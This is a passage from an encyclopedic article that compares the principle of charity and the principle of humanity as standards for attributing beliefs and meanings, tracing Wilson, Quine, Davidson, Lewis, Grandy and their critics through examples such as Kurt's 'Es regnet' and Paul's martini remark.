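# The principle of charity and the principle of humanity: two standards for attributing beliefs to others

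## Why attributing beliefs requires a standard

The principle of charity and the principle of humanity are rival rules, in the philosophy of language and mind, for working out what another person believes and what their words mean. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity chooses the reading on which most of the person's beliefs are true, as far as the interpreter can judge. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity chooses the reading on which the person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related in much the same way as the interpreter's own, even if that makes some of the beliefs false. Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, and Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. Anthropologists, psychologists and historians of philosophy have since taken up the dispute because they too must interpret people who say things that sound false,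 and researchers who study language models have recently taken it up as well.

### A sentence that sounds false

Donald Davidson, charity's most influential defender, introduced the problem with an example in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the shorter rear mast stands. The listener is sure that this boat is a ketch. Perhaps the speaker uses "yawl" in the usual sense and has misjudged the boat, in which case he has a false belief. Or perhaps he has seen the boat clearly and uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, in which case his belief is true and only his vocabulary is unusual.

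Davidson thought it more plausible that the speaker uses the word in an unusual way, provided the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view. If the boat were a mile off in fog, a mistake about the boat would be the better guess, even though the speaker's words would be the same.

The listener could ask where the rear mast is, but the answer will come in words too. "Behind the rudder post" helps only if the speaker uses "behind" and "rudder post" in the ordinary way. Friends can safely assume this, because they share a language and thousands of beliefs, and only a single word is in doubt. The listener must still choose between attributing an unusual meaning and attributing a mistaken belief, but nearly everything else the speaker means and believes is already settled.

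### Belief, desire and behaviour

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. According to the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers today class it as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude towards a proposition, or roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, and a person can believe it in either language. Desire is also a propositional attitude. A farmer can want it to rain tomorrow, just as she can believe that it will.

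The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out the usual way to tell beliefs from desires, which is by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. If the farmer believes that it will rain and it stays dry, her belief was wrong. If she wanted rain and got none, she is disappointed but has made no mistake.

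An interpreter can observe behaviour, but not the beliefs and desires that together produce it. Suppose a woman opens an umbrella on a grey morning. She may believe it is about to rain and want to stay dry, or believe the sun is coming out and want shade. She may also have no view about the weather and want to check the umbrella for holes. Each explanation fits what she does. Watching her for longer will rule some of them out, but only with the help of further guesses, because whatever she does next will also depend on both a belief and a desire. An interpreter who favours a hypothesis about her beliefs can usually keep it by changing the desires attributed to her, and can protect a hypothesis about her desires by changing the beliefs.

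People often say what they believe, but only someone who knows what their words mean can learn their beliefs this way.

### Interpretation from scratch

To find out how much ordinary listeners take for granted, philosophers imagine radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts with no knowledge of the subject's language, beliefs or desires. David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) calls the subject Karl and supposes that the interpreter knows every physical fact about him, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and even the charges of his particles. From these facts she must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean.

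Davidson's interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true, meaning that he accepts it, before she knows what it means. This evidence is useful because it doesn't assume what she is trying to find out. A speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, so Davidson called holding true "the vector of two forces".

Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* discusses another of Davidson's examples, in which a German speaker named Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and not otherwise. The natural interpretation is that the sentence means that it is raining and that Kurt notices rain. Alternatively, the sentence could mean that it is dry, and Kurt could always get the weather backwards. He would still accept the sentence exactly when it rains, because that is when he thinks it is dry. Observing when he accepts "Es regnet" therefore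 cannot distinguish the two interpretations.

The rest of Kurt's behaviour does not settle what he believes. If he puts up an umbrella in the rain, he may think it is raining and want to stay dry, but he may also think it is dry and like opening umbrellas on dry days. Anyone would rightly reject the second interpretation, because people do not get the weather backwards every day of their lives and do not have desires like that. An interpreter who rejects it for these reasons is already applying a standard for attributing beliefs and desires, and she did not get that standard from watching Kurt.

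The interpreter's problem is like solving one equation with two unknowns. There are endless solutions to x + y = 10, but once x is 4, y has to be 6. If she knew what Kurt believed, she could work out what the sentences he accepts mean, and if she knew what they meant, she could work out his beliefs. She knows neither to begin with, so she must suppose something about one to learn anything about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a procedure in which she tests her first assignment of meanings against what the speaker says later, revises the beliefs she has credited him with, uses those to improve the meanings, and repeats the process until both are stable.

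W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, had imagined a similar task for a linguist translating an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells the case, the linguist reflects that in the speaker's position she would say "Lo, a rabbit!", so she tentatively translates him that way. This is projection, which means working out what someone believes by asking what one would believe in their place. Next she has to divide the sentence into words, perhaps taking "ga" to mean "there" and "gai" to mean "rabbit". But her evidence bears on whole sentences, and ultimately on her whole account of the language, so another linguist could divide the sentence differently and fit the same evidence by changing other parts of the account.

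The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports Quine's conclusion that no translation is uniquely correct. Davidson agreed that several theories would survive, but according to the Encyclopedia's account of him, he found this no more alarming than having both Fahrenheit and Celsius, since the surviving theories describe the same pattern in the speaker's behaviour. Lewis conceded less. He accepted that where no interpretation meets every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. But if two interpretations met every constraint perfectly and still disagreed about what Karl believes, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. All three were arguing about how many readings remain after an interpreter has applied some standard. Without a standard, the backwards reading of Kurt would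 also remain, and all three would have rejected it.

### Where charity and humanity part

An interpretation on which Kurt is wrong about the weather every day fails under both principles. It fails under charity because it makes him wrong so often, and under humanity because nobody could explain how he came to be so reliably wrong. The two principles agree in a great many cases, so people can talk to each other for years without having to choose between them.

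An interpreter has to choose between the two standards when someone has good reason to believe something false. Suppose Ana's team has met every Tuesday for years. While she is on leave, the team moves its meeting to Thursday, and a new committee starts meeting on Tuesdays. Nobody tells Ana. On her first day back she says, "The meeting is on Tuesday." She is wrong if she means her team's meeting and right if she means the committee's. An interpreter who only wants her sentence to be true will decide that she means the committee's meeting, though she has never heard of the committee. An interpreter who asks what a person with Ana's history would think will decide that she means her team's meeting and has made a mistake anyone in her place would have made.

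A defender of charity can reply that the principle concerns all of Ana's beliefs, not just this one. She also believes that she has been going to the meeting for years and that her own team runs it. Those beliefs are true of the team's meeting and false of the committee's, so counting all her beliefs may well favour the sensible reading. This is a fair reply, but it makes the answer depend on how many of her beliefs come out true. If the committee also met at ten, in the old room, with the old chairman, the count would shift back towards the committee's meeting, even though what Ana has seen and heard would be the same.

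Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism* reports Simon Blackburn's short version of the contrast, that an interpreter maximises truth under charity and intelligibility under humanity. Defenders of charity seldom hold it in this simple form, which is easy to attack. Davidson's policy of counting speakers right left room for "explicable error", and the rule Lewis called "charity" already allows for the errors a person's evidence would lead to. Much of the dispute is about whether such allowances are exceptions to a rule about truth or a sign that truth was the wrong thing to maximise.

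### Fairness, discovery and the nature of belief

"Charity" also has a popular sense, being fair to an opponent in an argument. Theorists of argument borrowed the word from philosophers of language, and Lewiński takes Michael Scriven's 1976 account as the classic one. Scriven told critics to make the best possible interpretation of what they are studying. His reasons were partly ethical, since a critic ought to be fair, and partly practical, since an opponent can easily reword a weak version of an argument to escape the objection. Trudy Govier pointed out that a critic who ignores this advice may be unfair or imprudent but still understands what the other person is saying. She already knows the language and roughly what her opponent thinks, while the radical interpreter knows neither. The dispute between charity and humanity is about how to interpret someone from that starting point, not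 about how to treat opponents in debate, so even a harsh critic could hold either principle.

Her problem contains two questions that philosophers do not always keep apart. One is how an interpreter finds out what someone believes. The other is what makes it true that the person believes it. A nurse finds out that a patient has a fever by reading a thermometer, but the reading is not what makes it a fever.

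Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described how people attribute beliefs to each other in daily life. They assume that a person believes the truths that her experience has made available to her and that bear on her interests. Someone who was awake and able to see while a friend loaded a gun beside her will have trouble persuading anyone that she didn't know it was loaded. A false belief needs a special history, consisting mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he believes, truly, that he seems to see one. When people can't find such a history, they hesitate to attribute the false belief. A biologist Dennett knew once took a call from a man in a bar who wanted to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits were birds. When told that they were not, the man swore and hung up. Dennett thought that the man might really have believed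 that rabbits were birds, but that it would take "a bit of a story" to make anyone accept that he did.

Taken purely as a method, such a rule only has to work most of the time. An interpreter who trusts it will be wrong about someone whose beliefs are mostly false.

Lewis said explicitly that he was asking how the physical facts about Karl settle what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could discover the facts about Karl's mind. He used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise this question, but could have done without it. His answer was that the constraints on interpretation belong to the common-sense theory of persons, which implicitly defines belief and desire. A set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to that theory. If charity, in its truth-counting form, is one of the defining principles, an interpreter cannot overlook a person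 with mostly false beliefs, because no such person could exist. Any interpretation that made someone mostly wrong would be incorrect.

Interpretationism goes further, holding that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Byrne calls this view interpretivism. In his formulation, a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be inclined to attribute that belief to her, and philosophers can know this without empirical research. The interpreter must not start with a list of the person's beliefs, or the claim would be empty. The account does not explain belief in terms of something more basic, because the interpreter's own judgements are beliefs.

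Byrne finds interpretationism in both Dennett and Davidson, though not in Lewis, but he thinks their interpreters differ. Dennett's interpreter follows everyday practice but avoids its mistakes, while Davidson's works like a scientist who has just arrived in a completely unfamiliar land. Dennett used the term "interpretationism" for a more relativistic view, on which asking whether a man has a certain belief is like asking whether he has style. He contrasted this with a realism on which it is like asking whether he has a virus, and he wanted to keep part of each view. On his account, belief is perfectly objective, but an observer can discern it only by treating the believer as a rational agent and checking whether the resulting predictions are correct.

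The choice between charity and humanity matters greatly to an interpretationist, because the ideal interpreter's standard determines who believes what. If that interpreter chose interpretations only by counting true beliefs, and the count favoured the interpretation about the committee, Ana really would have a belief about a committee she has never heard of. Such a result is a much more serious problem for a definition of belief than for a rule of thumb, which can still be useful if it is occasionally wrong.

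Some philosophers doubt that the way an interpreter has to work shows anything about the nature of belief. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports. For example, an interpreter may have to assume that Kurt is mostly right in order to begin interpreting him. Whether Kurt is in fact mostly right looks like a further question, and Davidson needed an argument to show that it isn't.

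## 1959–1977: Charity as making a speaker's beliefs true

Neil Wilson introduced the principle of charity in "Substances without Substrata" (1959) to explain how a name comes to stand for one particular person or thing. His answer depended on counting true sentences. Quine and then Davidson used the idea for much broader purposes, and each changed it.

### Whom Charles means by "Caesar"

Wilson imagined a man called Charles who uses the name "Caesar" in just five assertions. Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) and was married to Boadicea, the British queen who rebelled against Rome about a century after Julius Caesar died. An interpreter understands the rest of Charles's vocabulary but knows no Roman history. In Siantonas's retelling in *Knowledge and Content* (2023),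 the interpreter sets out to check every individual in the universe against the five sentences.

No one makes all five statements true. Julius Caesar makes only the first four true, and Boadicea's husband, Prasutagus, makes only the last one true. One of Caesar's soldiers might make one true by having crossed the Rubicon, and nearly everyone else makes none true. Wilson's rule selects the individual who makes the most of Charles's statements true. That individual is Julius Caesar, so Charles is mistaken about Caesar's marriage.

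The rule takes no account of how Charles acquired his opinions. Siantonas suggests that Charles might, as a boy, have memorised four true sentences and four false ones about Caesar, then forgotten three of the false ones. Four of the five he still remembered would be true, but only by luck.

Wilson described an investigation, but he was asking how words "hook up with things". Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, stresses that the rule was part of an account of what makes a name stand for its bearer, not merely advice on finding the bearer. Wilson gave no direct argument for the rule, but Siantonas offers one on his behalf by treating each of Charles's statements as a partial instruction for using the name. "Caesar conquered Gaul" then works rather like "Let 'Caesar' stand for whoever conquered Gaul". If nobody satisfies every instruction, the name goes to whoever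 satisfies the most. This explains why Charles can still be talking about somebody when one of his statements is false. But the instructions are useful only to someone who already understands "conquered" and "Gaul", and a radical interpreter understands neither.

### Quine on silliness and bad translation

Quine cited Wilson's principle in a footnote to *Word and Object* (1960) and applied it mainly to logical words. The linguist he imagines can identify these by watching which sentences people accept and reject. If adding a word to a short sentence always makes people reject what they had accepted and accept what they had rejected, she translates the word as "not". If people accept a compound of two short sentences exactly when they accept both of them, she translates the joining word as "and". The sentences have to be short because long ones can confuse anyone.

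If a traveller reports that a people accept contradictions such as "It is raining and it is not raining", Quine's tests imply that the traveller has mistranslated them. People who accept a sentence formed with a word for "and" accept both halves, and people who accept a sentence reject its negation. So people who really accept the supposed contradiction can't be using one word to mean "and" and the other to mean "not". Quine compared this mistake to that of a translator who hears a Spaniard say "No hay nada" ("There is nothing") and accuses him of denying that there is nothing. A more sober translator treats "no" and "nada" as two halves of one negative.

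Quine's reason was that a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument about miracles. Hume thought that even impressive testimony for a miracle was more likely to be false than true. Similarly, if a linguist concludes after three months of fieldwork that a whole community can't use "and", it is more likely that the linguist has misunderstood a word.

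This reasoning extends beyond logic, but not to every falsehood. Siantonas gives the examples of mistaking food for poison, night for day, or joyously dancing children for dead ones. A linguist whose translation attributes such mistakes to speakers should suspect the translation. But a tribe with no telescopes may well be wrong about the distance to the moon, so attributing that mistake to them does not make a translation worse. Under Wilson's rule, the mistake would still count against the translation.

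Jackman thinks Quine changed the principle so much that it was no longer Wilson's. Wilson had used it to explain what fixes the reference of a name, and Quine turned it into a rule of thumb for translators. Ten years later, in *Philosophy of Logic*, Quine shortened his advice to "Save the obvious". If people refuse to accept a sentence while they are standing in the rain, the linguist has a reason not to translate it as "It is raining". As Jackman points out, this protects only sentences that nearly everyone would accept without hesitation, whereas under Wilson's rule an interpreter could give up an obvious truth to save enough obscure ones. Quine's version is therefore easier to defend, since it depends less on the number of truths than on what people could hardly fail to notice.

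### From sentences held true to truth conditions

Davidson applied charity to a speaker's beliefs as well as to their whole language. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross describes Davidson as asking what someone could know that would enable her to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without already assuming facts about meaning.

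Davidson's answer to the first question, which he had been developing since 1967, was a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. For Kurt's sentence, the theory should imply that "Es regnet", said by a person at a certain time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time. Since Kurt can build endlessly many sentences from a limited stock of words, the theory has to derive each sentence's truth conditions from its words and how they are combined, as the logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to do for formal languages. Someone who knows the truth conditions of "Es regnet" and "Es schneit" ("It is snowing"), and knows how "und" works, can then understand "Es regnet und es schneit" without having heard it before.

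The interpreter's first evidence is which sentences Kurt holds true. Sincere assertions show this most plainly, but orders and questions help too. A man who orders someone to shut the door presumably thinks that it isn't shut, and a man who asks whether it is shut presumably doesn't know. Siantonas adds that a speaker may have been joking if listeners laugh, and probably means what he says if he angrily repeats it after someone contradicts him. To draw these conclusions, the interpreter needs some idea of what people want and intend.

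She looks next for the logical words, much as Quine's linguist did, and then for sentences that people accept only on some occasions. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" at eight on a wet morning and rejects it at noon, when the sun is out. Other speakers do the same, with a few exceptions. In one of Siantonas's examples, a man standing some way from a window on a cloudy day sees water running down the glass and says "Es regnet". Kurt objects, because he is right beside the window and can see that the water is only condensation.

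So far she knows when people hold the sentence true, but not when it is true. She uses charity to infer the second from the first. She assumes that people generally hold such a sentence true in the circumstances that make it true, and concludes that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining nearby. This rules out the interpretation on which Kurt always gets the weather backwards.

The remaining sentences are ones that people accept or reject whatever is going on around them, such as general claims about gold or grandmothers. She interprets these using the words she has already worked out, and again prefers meanings that make the accepted sentences true. She can then use the meanings to attribute beliefs. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, and she knows it means that it is raining, so she can conclude that he believes it is raining. The man who saw the condensation held the same sentence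 true when it was dry outside, so he had a false belief, and she can also see how he came to hold it.

The interpreter has to judge what is true by her own opinions, which may be mistaken, as Davidson acknowledged in "Thought and Talk" (1975). Her method directly produces agreement between her and the speaker. If a neighbour is hosing the roof, and the interpreter and Kurt both mistake the water for rain, she will wrongly count his sentence as true.

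Charity also cannot help her choose between interpretations on which Kurt is equally often right. He accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining. Because an hour always lasts sixty minutes, he also accepts it when it is raining and an hour lasts sixty minutes. According to Siantonas, Davidson later replied that an interpreter needs statements that follow from an adequate theory of the whole language and have the force of laws. An interpreter who has barely begun has no such theory, so this does not help her much. Siantonas suggests that she could give more weight to conditions that Kurt is likely to notice, such as the rain. This seems sensible, but it means considering what Kurt notices as well as how often he is right.

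### Two arguments for charity

Quine thought that a charitable translation was more likely to be correct, but Davidson thought that an interpreter had no alternative to charity. He wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that "Charity is forced on us", because it is a condition of having a workable theory of what someone means. Dresner (2011) notes in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication* that Davidson later admitted that the word "charity" was somewhat misleading, since the interpreter does the speaker no favour. Davidson had two arguments for this stronger claim, though he did not separate them as Siantonas does.

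One argument is about whether to treat something as a believer at all. In a passage from "Radical Interpretation" (1973) quoted by Jackman, Davidson argues that if we cannot interpret a creature's behaviour as revealing beliefs that are largely consistent and largely true by our own standards, we have "no reason to count the creature as ...", or to think that it believes or says anything.

Someone could decide that when a gate creaks in the wind, a long creak means that the moon is made of glass and a short one means that all horses are dead. Nothing the gate did could refute him if he accepted that it was wrong every time. If an interpretation were allowed to make its subject wrong about everything, anything that made a noise could be a speaker. Kurt differs from the gate because his sounds are connected with rain, snow and supper in ways that make sense if he is talking about them.

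This is a good reason to require some success, but less clearly a reason to require mostly true beliefs. Davidson asked for both consistency and truth, and Jackman objects that he merged two different principles. A boy whose family keeps him in an isolated house and lies to him about everything outside it may have a great many false beliefs about history, geography and other people. But if he draws sensible conclusions from what he hears, acts on them, and becomes suspicious when two of the lies conflict, he clearly has beliefs, unlike the gate. Davidson could reply that the boy also has many true beliefs about the house, the garden and his dinner. That may be so, but the boy's rational coherence is at least as good a sign that he has beliefs as the number of them that are true.

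One of Davidson's examples depends only on coherence. "Thought and Talk" describes a man pulling on both ends of a rope. The man might be struggling against himself because he wants to move the rope in two incompatible directions, but it would take an elaborate story to make this believable. If he wants to break the rope, there is nothing to explain. The second interpretation is obviously better, though it gives him no more true beliefs than the first.

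Davidson's other argument starts from the claim that what a belief is about depends on its place in a pattern of other beliefs. A person can't even wonder whether a gun is loaded without believing such things as that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object. Davidson doubted that the required beliefs formed a definite list, but he thought that a person needed endlessly many of them and that most had to be true.

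Siantonas illustrates the argument with someone who says, "There is milk in the fridge." If she knows that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold and that milk keeps better in the cold, then even if she is wrong about the milk, it is clear what she is wrong about. Suppose instead that she says the fridge is buried under the lawn, was born in March and eats grass roots. An interpreter could credit her with bizarre beliefs about a kitchen appliance, but he should eventually consider whether "fridge" is her word for a mole.

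Davidson's example of the ketch and the yawl illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. When his friend calls a ketch a yawl, the listener can ask whether the friend has misjudged the position of a mast only because he assumes the friend sees a two-masted boat sailing by. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the listener reinterprets "yawl" to "preserve a reasonable theory of belief", rather than simply to maximize the number of true beliefs. A listener who cared only about making his friend's sentence true would reinterpret the word even in fog, when a mistake about the boat is easy to explain.

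Davidson concluded from this argument that an interpreter can rule out massive error in advance. If someone has too many false beliefs about a thing, it is no longer clear that the beliefs are about that thing. The argument supports the claim that someone needs some true beliefs about a thing to be mistaken about it, but it doesn't obviously follow that the true beliefs must outnumber the false ones. Ten true beliefs about a fridge might be enough for someone to have a hundred false ones about it.

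Dresner offers Davidson a way to defend the claim that most of a speaker's beliefs are true. A speaker's background beliefs are largely trivial truths, such as that this is a cat, that is a table, and the cat is on the table. People have countless beliefs like these, which could easily outnumber their errors about the gods or the stars. This makes Davidson's conclusion much easier to accept but less useful, because two interpreters can agree on everything a speaker believes about cats and tables and still disagree about what the speaker thinks of the gods.

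### Why true beliefs cannot be counted

Wilson could count true statements because Charles made only five, but the result depends on how Charles divides up what he says. Suppose Charles puts the first four claims about Caesar into one long sentence and the marriage to Boadicea into another. Julius Caesar and Prasutagus then make one statement true each, so the count is tied, although Charles has told us the same things as before.

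Beliefs are harder to count than statements, because they have consequences. Jackman gives the example of someone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs. This commits her to thinking that he has more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, and so on. If John has only two, she is wrong that he has three and wrong that he has more than two, but her false belief also commits her to infinitely many true ones, such as that he has fewer than four dogs, fewer than five, and fewer than six.

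Suppose a speaker wrongly believes that John has three dogs. She is then committed to infinitely many falsehoods, such as "John has three dogs and one is a number", "John has three dogs and two is a number", and so on. In general, anyone who is right about one thing and wrong about another is committed to infinitely many truths and equally many falsehoods. If an interpreter tries to choose the interpretation that gives an ordinary person the most true commitments, every interpretation will tie.

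Davidson saw at least part of this problem. In "Thought and Talk", he wrote that a good theory of interpretation maximizes agreement between interpreter and speaker, then added that "optimize" might be a better word because there are infinitely many sentences. Siantonas finds the same shift in "Radical Interpretation", published two years earlier.

Davidson also made the change because some disagreements damage understanding more than others. It is easier to understand a speaker who disagrees with us about what causes earthquakes than one who disagrees about whether there is a table in front of him. He can more easily be wrong about how far away a tower is than about how far away it looks. An interpreter can hardly ever overrule him about some of his own attitudes, such as whether he wants a drink. Davidson thought no simple formula could capture these differences. To decide where a speaker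 is likely to have gone wrong, the interpreter may draw on everything she knows about how evidence supports beliefs.

Jackman proposes to weigh commitments instead of counting them. One commitment weighs more than another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that they could not both be true. If Charles found out that no single man had done all five things, he would probably drop the claim about Boadicea and keep the rest. But if he had spent years writing a history of Boadicea's family and had picked up the other four claims from a quiz, he might keep that claim and give up the others. "Caesar" would then be his name for Prasutagus, even though only one of the five claims is true of him. Jackman accepts that these weights will sometimes be indeterminate. For example, a speaker might keep A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. Jackman thinks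 that what the speaker means is then indeterminate too.

Weighing also helps when a simple count seems to give the wrong answer. Jackman imagines that he often says "It is raining" when the drops on his head are coming from air conditioners. If "rain" as he uses it included such drops, more of his statements would be true. Jackman replies that charity applies to a speaker's language as a whole, and that applying it to one sentence at a time is often misleading. The speaker presumably also believes that rain falls from the sky, and would take his statement back if he looked up and saw the air conditioner.

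Critics continued to object to the language of quantity. Dresner reports that Steve Fuller argued in 1988 that talk of maximizing agreement is incoherent because nobody can count truths or agreements. Davidson conceded in 1999 that such talk was loose, but replied that interpreters give it content in particular cases and can make charitable decisions without counting. This is a reasonable, if limited, answer. Someone who reads two translations of a letter can often tell, without counting sentences, that one makes better sense.

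Dresner thinks a difficulty remains, because if one interpretation secures a great deal of agreement, so does another that differs from it in a single detail. When Ana comes back from leave and says the meeting is on Tuesday, both interpretations of her remark leave nearly all her other beliefs unchanged. A general instruction to optimize agreement therefore doesn't determine which is better. Davidson's allowance for explicable error settles the choice, but only because it requires the interpreter to ask what Ana could have known.

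### Did the ancients believe that this earth was flat?

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson tested his second argument on the claim that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. He asked how clear it is that they did. Part of what identifies the earth, he argued, is that it belongs to the solar system, a group of large, cool, solid bodies going round a very large, hot star. He asked whether someone who believes none of this is certain to be thinking about the earth at all. Davidson said he didn't need an answer, because it was enough for his purposes if the question made his readers less confident.

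Siantonas describes this as the view that nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat, which is a little stronger than what Davidson wrote. Even Davidson's weaker suggestion looks doubtful when we apply it to actual people. According to Macmillan's *Flat Earth*, the first thinker of the Ionian school, in the sixth century BC, held that the earth was a disc floating on an ocean like a piece of wood. His younger associate Anaximander thought it was a column hanging in the air at the centre of the universe, three times as broad as it was high, with people living on the flat top.

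Although Anaximander did not know that the earth goes round the sun, he presumably knew that it was beneath his feet, that it had mountains and coasts, that crops grew in it, and that his city stood on it. He had as many ordinary true beliefs about the earth as his contemporaries, so if trivial truths provide the background that an error requires, he had plenty. Davidson's doubt arises only because he chose to identify the earth by astronomical facts, and he said in the same essay that disagreement about theoretical matters can be easier to tolerate than disagreement about what is evident.

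The test also has an awkward consequence for people who were right about the earth's shape. Aristotle argued that the earth was a sphere, and according to Bad Ancient's *Did people in ancient times believe the Earth was flat?*, this had become the most common view by the end of the fourth century BC. But Aristotle also thought the earth was at the centre of the universe and the sun went round it. If a person has to know about the solar system to have beliefs about this earth, then Aristotle did not believe that this earth was round.

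Siantonas notes that Aristotle was arguing against real opponents, and named Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus among them. If they had been thinking about something other than the earth, he would not have been disagreeing with them, so Siantonas thinks it is more charitable to Aristotle to accept that they held the view he was attacking. Siantonas also thinks an interpreter should consider the evidence these people had. Until someone compared the stars visible from widely separated places, it was not especially unreasonable to think the earth was flat. An interpreter has no reason to look for a hidden meaning in a belief that was reasonable at the time, even if it was completely wrong.

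### McGinn on contact without true beliefs

Colin McGinn attacked Davidson's second argument in "Charity, Interpretation, and Belief" (1977). He argued that an interpreter does not need charity to attribute relational beliefs, which are beliefs about a particular thing to which the believer stands in some relation, such as seeing it. Perception, or some other causal contact, can make a belief a belief about that thing, whether or not the person has true beliefs about it. (Grandy had already objected in 1973 that counting truths could credit people with beliefs about things they had never come across.)

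A woman who sees a scarecrow across a field at dusk may take it for her brother and think that he is waving and has started to walk towards her. Her beliefs are all false, but they are about the scarecrow because that is what she sees. Similarly, Anaximander walked on the earth and looked at it every day. On McGinn's view, this contact could make the earth the subject of his beliefs even if he was wrong about its shape, position and motion.

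Saul Kripke had made a related point about names, which Jackman counts among the standard objections to Wilson's kind of charity. Kripke argued that people who use Kurt Gödel's name would still be referring to that logician even if everything they believed about him turned out to be false of him and true of somebody else. Under Wilson's rule, by contrast, if all five of Charles's statements were true of an obscure centurion, Charles would be referring to the centurion when he said "Caesar", however he had learned the name.

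Davidson can reply that the woman in the field is right about some things. She believes that something is standing there, that it is about the size of a man, and that it is some way off. If she thought she was indoors listening to a piano, it would be hard to say she had mistaken the scarecrow for anything. The reply is fair, but it requires only a few true beliefs, and Davidson had claimed that most of a person's beliefs must be true.

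He can also ask why her belief is about the scarecrow and not some other cause of the belief. Sunlight struck the straw, entered her eye and affected her retina, and these events all helped to produce her belief. To pick out the scarecrow, an interpreter may have to consider which choice makes sense of the rest of what she thinks and does.

Another reply is that seeing the scarecrow may settle which object the woman has in mind, but not what she believes about it. She can take it for her brother only if she has the concept of a brother, and Davidson would say that this requires many true beliefs about brothers. McGinn's point about relational beliefs doesn't address this. He evidently thought it needed an answer, since he argued in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, a companion paper of 1986, that an interpreter doesn't need charity to attribute shared concepts either.

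In his later work Davidson gave causes a central place in his theory. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reports his conclusion that, in the most basic cases, beliefs are about the objects and events that cause them. If rain normally causes Kurt to accept "Es regnet", the sentence is about rain and will normally be true when he accepts it. For simple sentences like this, causal contact and charity lead an interpreter to the same answer. They can still lead to different answers about a name like "Caesar", which Charles learned from other people two thousand years after its bearer died.

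## 1973–1974: Grandy's principle of humanity and Lewis's rational subject

In *Reference, meaning, and belief*, Grandy (1973) tried to improve Quine's account of translation. He objected to counting truths and proposed a new principle for choosing between translations. A year later, Lewis kept the word "charity" but used it for a rule about what a person ought to believe, given the life he has led. Both rules allow that a person can have good reasons for a false belief.

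### What a translation is for

Grandy thought that people translate each other mainly to predict and explain behaviour. We learn some of a woman's beliefs and desires by translating her words, and these help us work out what she will do. If we translate one of her sentences as "The last bus leaves at ten", and we know that she wants to catch it, we expect her to get ready to leave shortly before ten.

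This last step requires what Grandy called "some model of the agent", a way of getting from beliefs and desires to actions. Decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice, is one candidate. According to Gibson's *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* (2010), Grandy allowed that it might work for someone with a complete list of the woman's beliefs and desires, but objected that "this is not what we do in practice". Instead, we use ourselves as the model by imagining that we have the few beliefs and desires that seem relevant and asking what we would do.

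The method works only if her beliefs and desires are connected in roughly the way ours are. Siantonas imagines two translations of a bridegroom's remarks. In the first, he wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy. We can predict he will dance anyway, because we know how much a wedding dance matters to people. In the second, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots Leeds United have on goal. We understand each attitude separately, but we have no idea what he will do. He may want Leeds to lose, or he may think a team with fewer shots scores more goals. Grandy concluded that a translation is useless to us if it makes the connections "too bizarre for us to make sense of".

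Grandy therefore proposed the principle of humanity as a "pragmatic constraint on translation". It requires that the "pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" that the translator attributes to others be "as similar to our own as possible".

Grandy's principle concerns the relations among beliefs, desires and the world, so the beliefs themselves can be very different from ours. A sailor may think an island is a week away when it is two days away, because he has only sailed there against the wind. We disagree with him about the distance, but we would have formed the same belief from the same voyages.

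Grandy thought Quine was right to protect agreement about obvious truths, but that the idea needed to be more general. Obviousness comes in degrees, and it also depends on a speaker's attention, expectations, instruments and past experience. It may be obvious to a sailor with binoculars that a boat is a ketch, but not to a passenger without his glasses. Grandy suspected that Quine had ignored these factors because they are hard to define in terms of observable behaviour.

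Gibson complains that the principle is vague because Grandy never specified which relations have to be similar. Grandy did give one example, set at a party.

### The man with a martini

Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man who is drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man he is looking at is not a philosopher, but another man, who is drinking a martini out of sight in the garden, is. Paul does not know that the second man exists.

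| Standard | Paul means the man he sees | Paul means the man in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of this one sentence | False | True |
| Truth of everything Paul believes about the man | One mistake among many truths | Right about his profession, wrong about where he is and how he looks |
| Likeness to what we would think in Paul's place | We could easily make this mistake | We would have no opinion about him |

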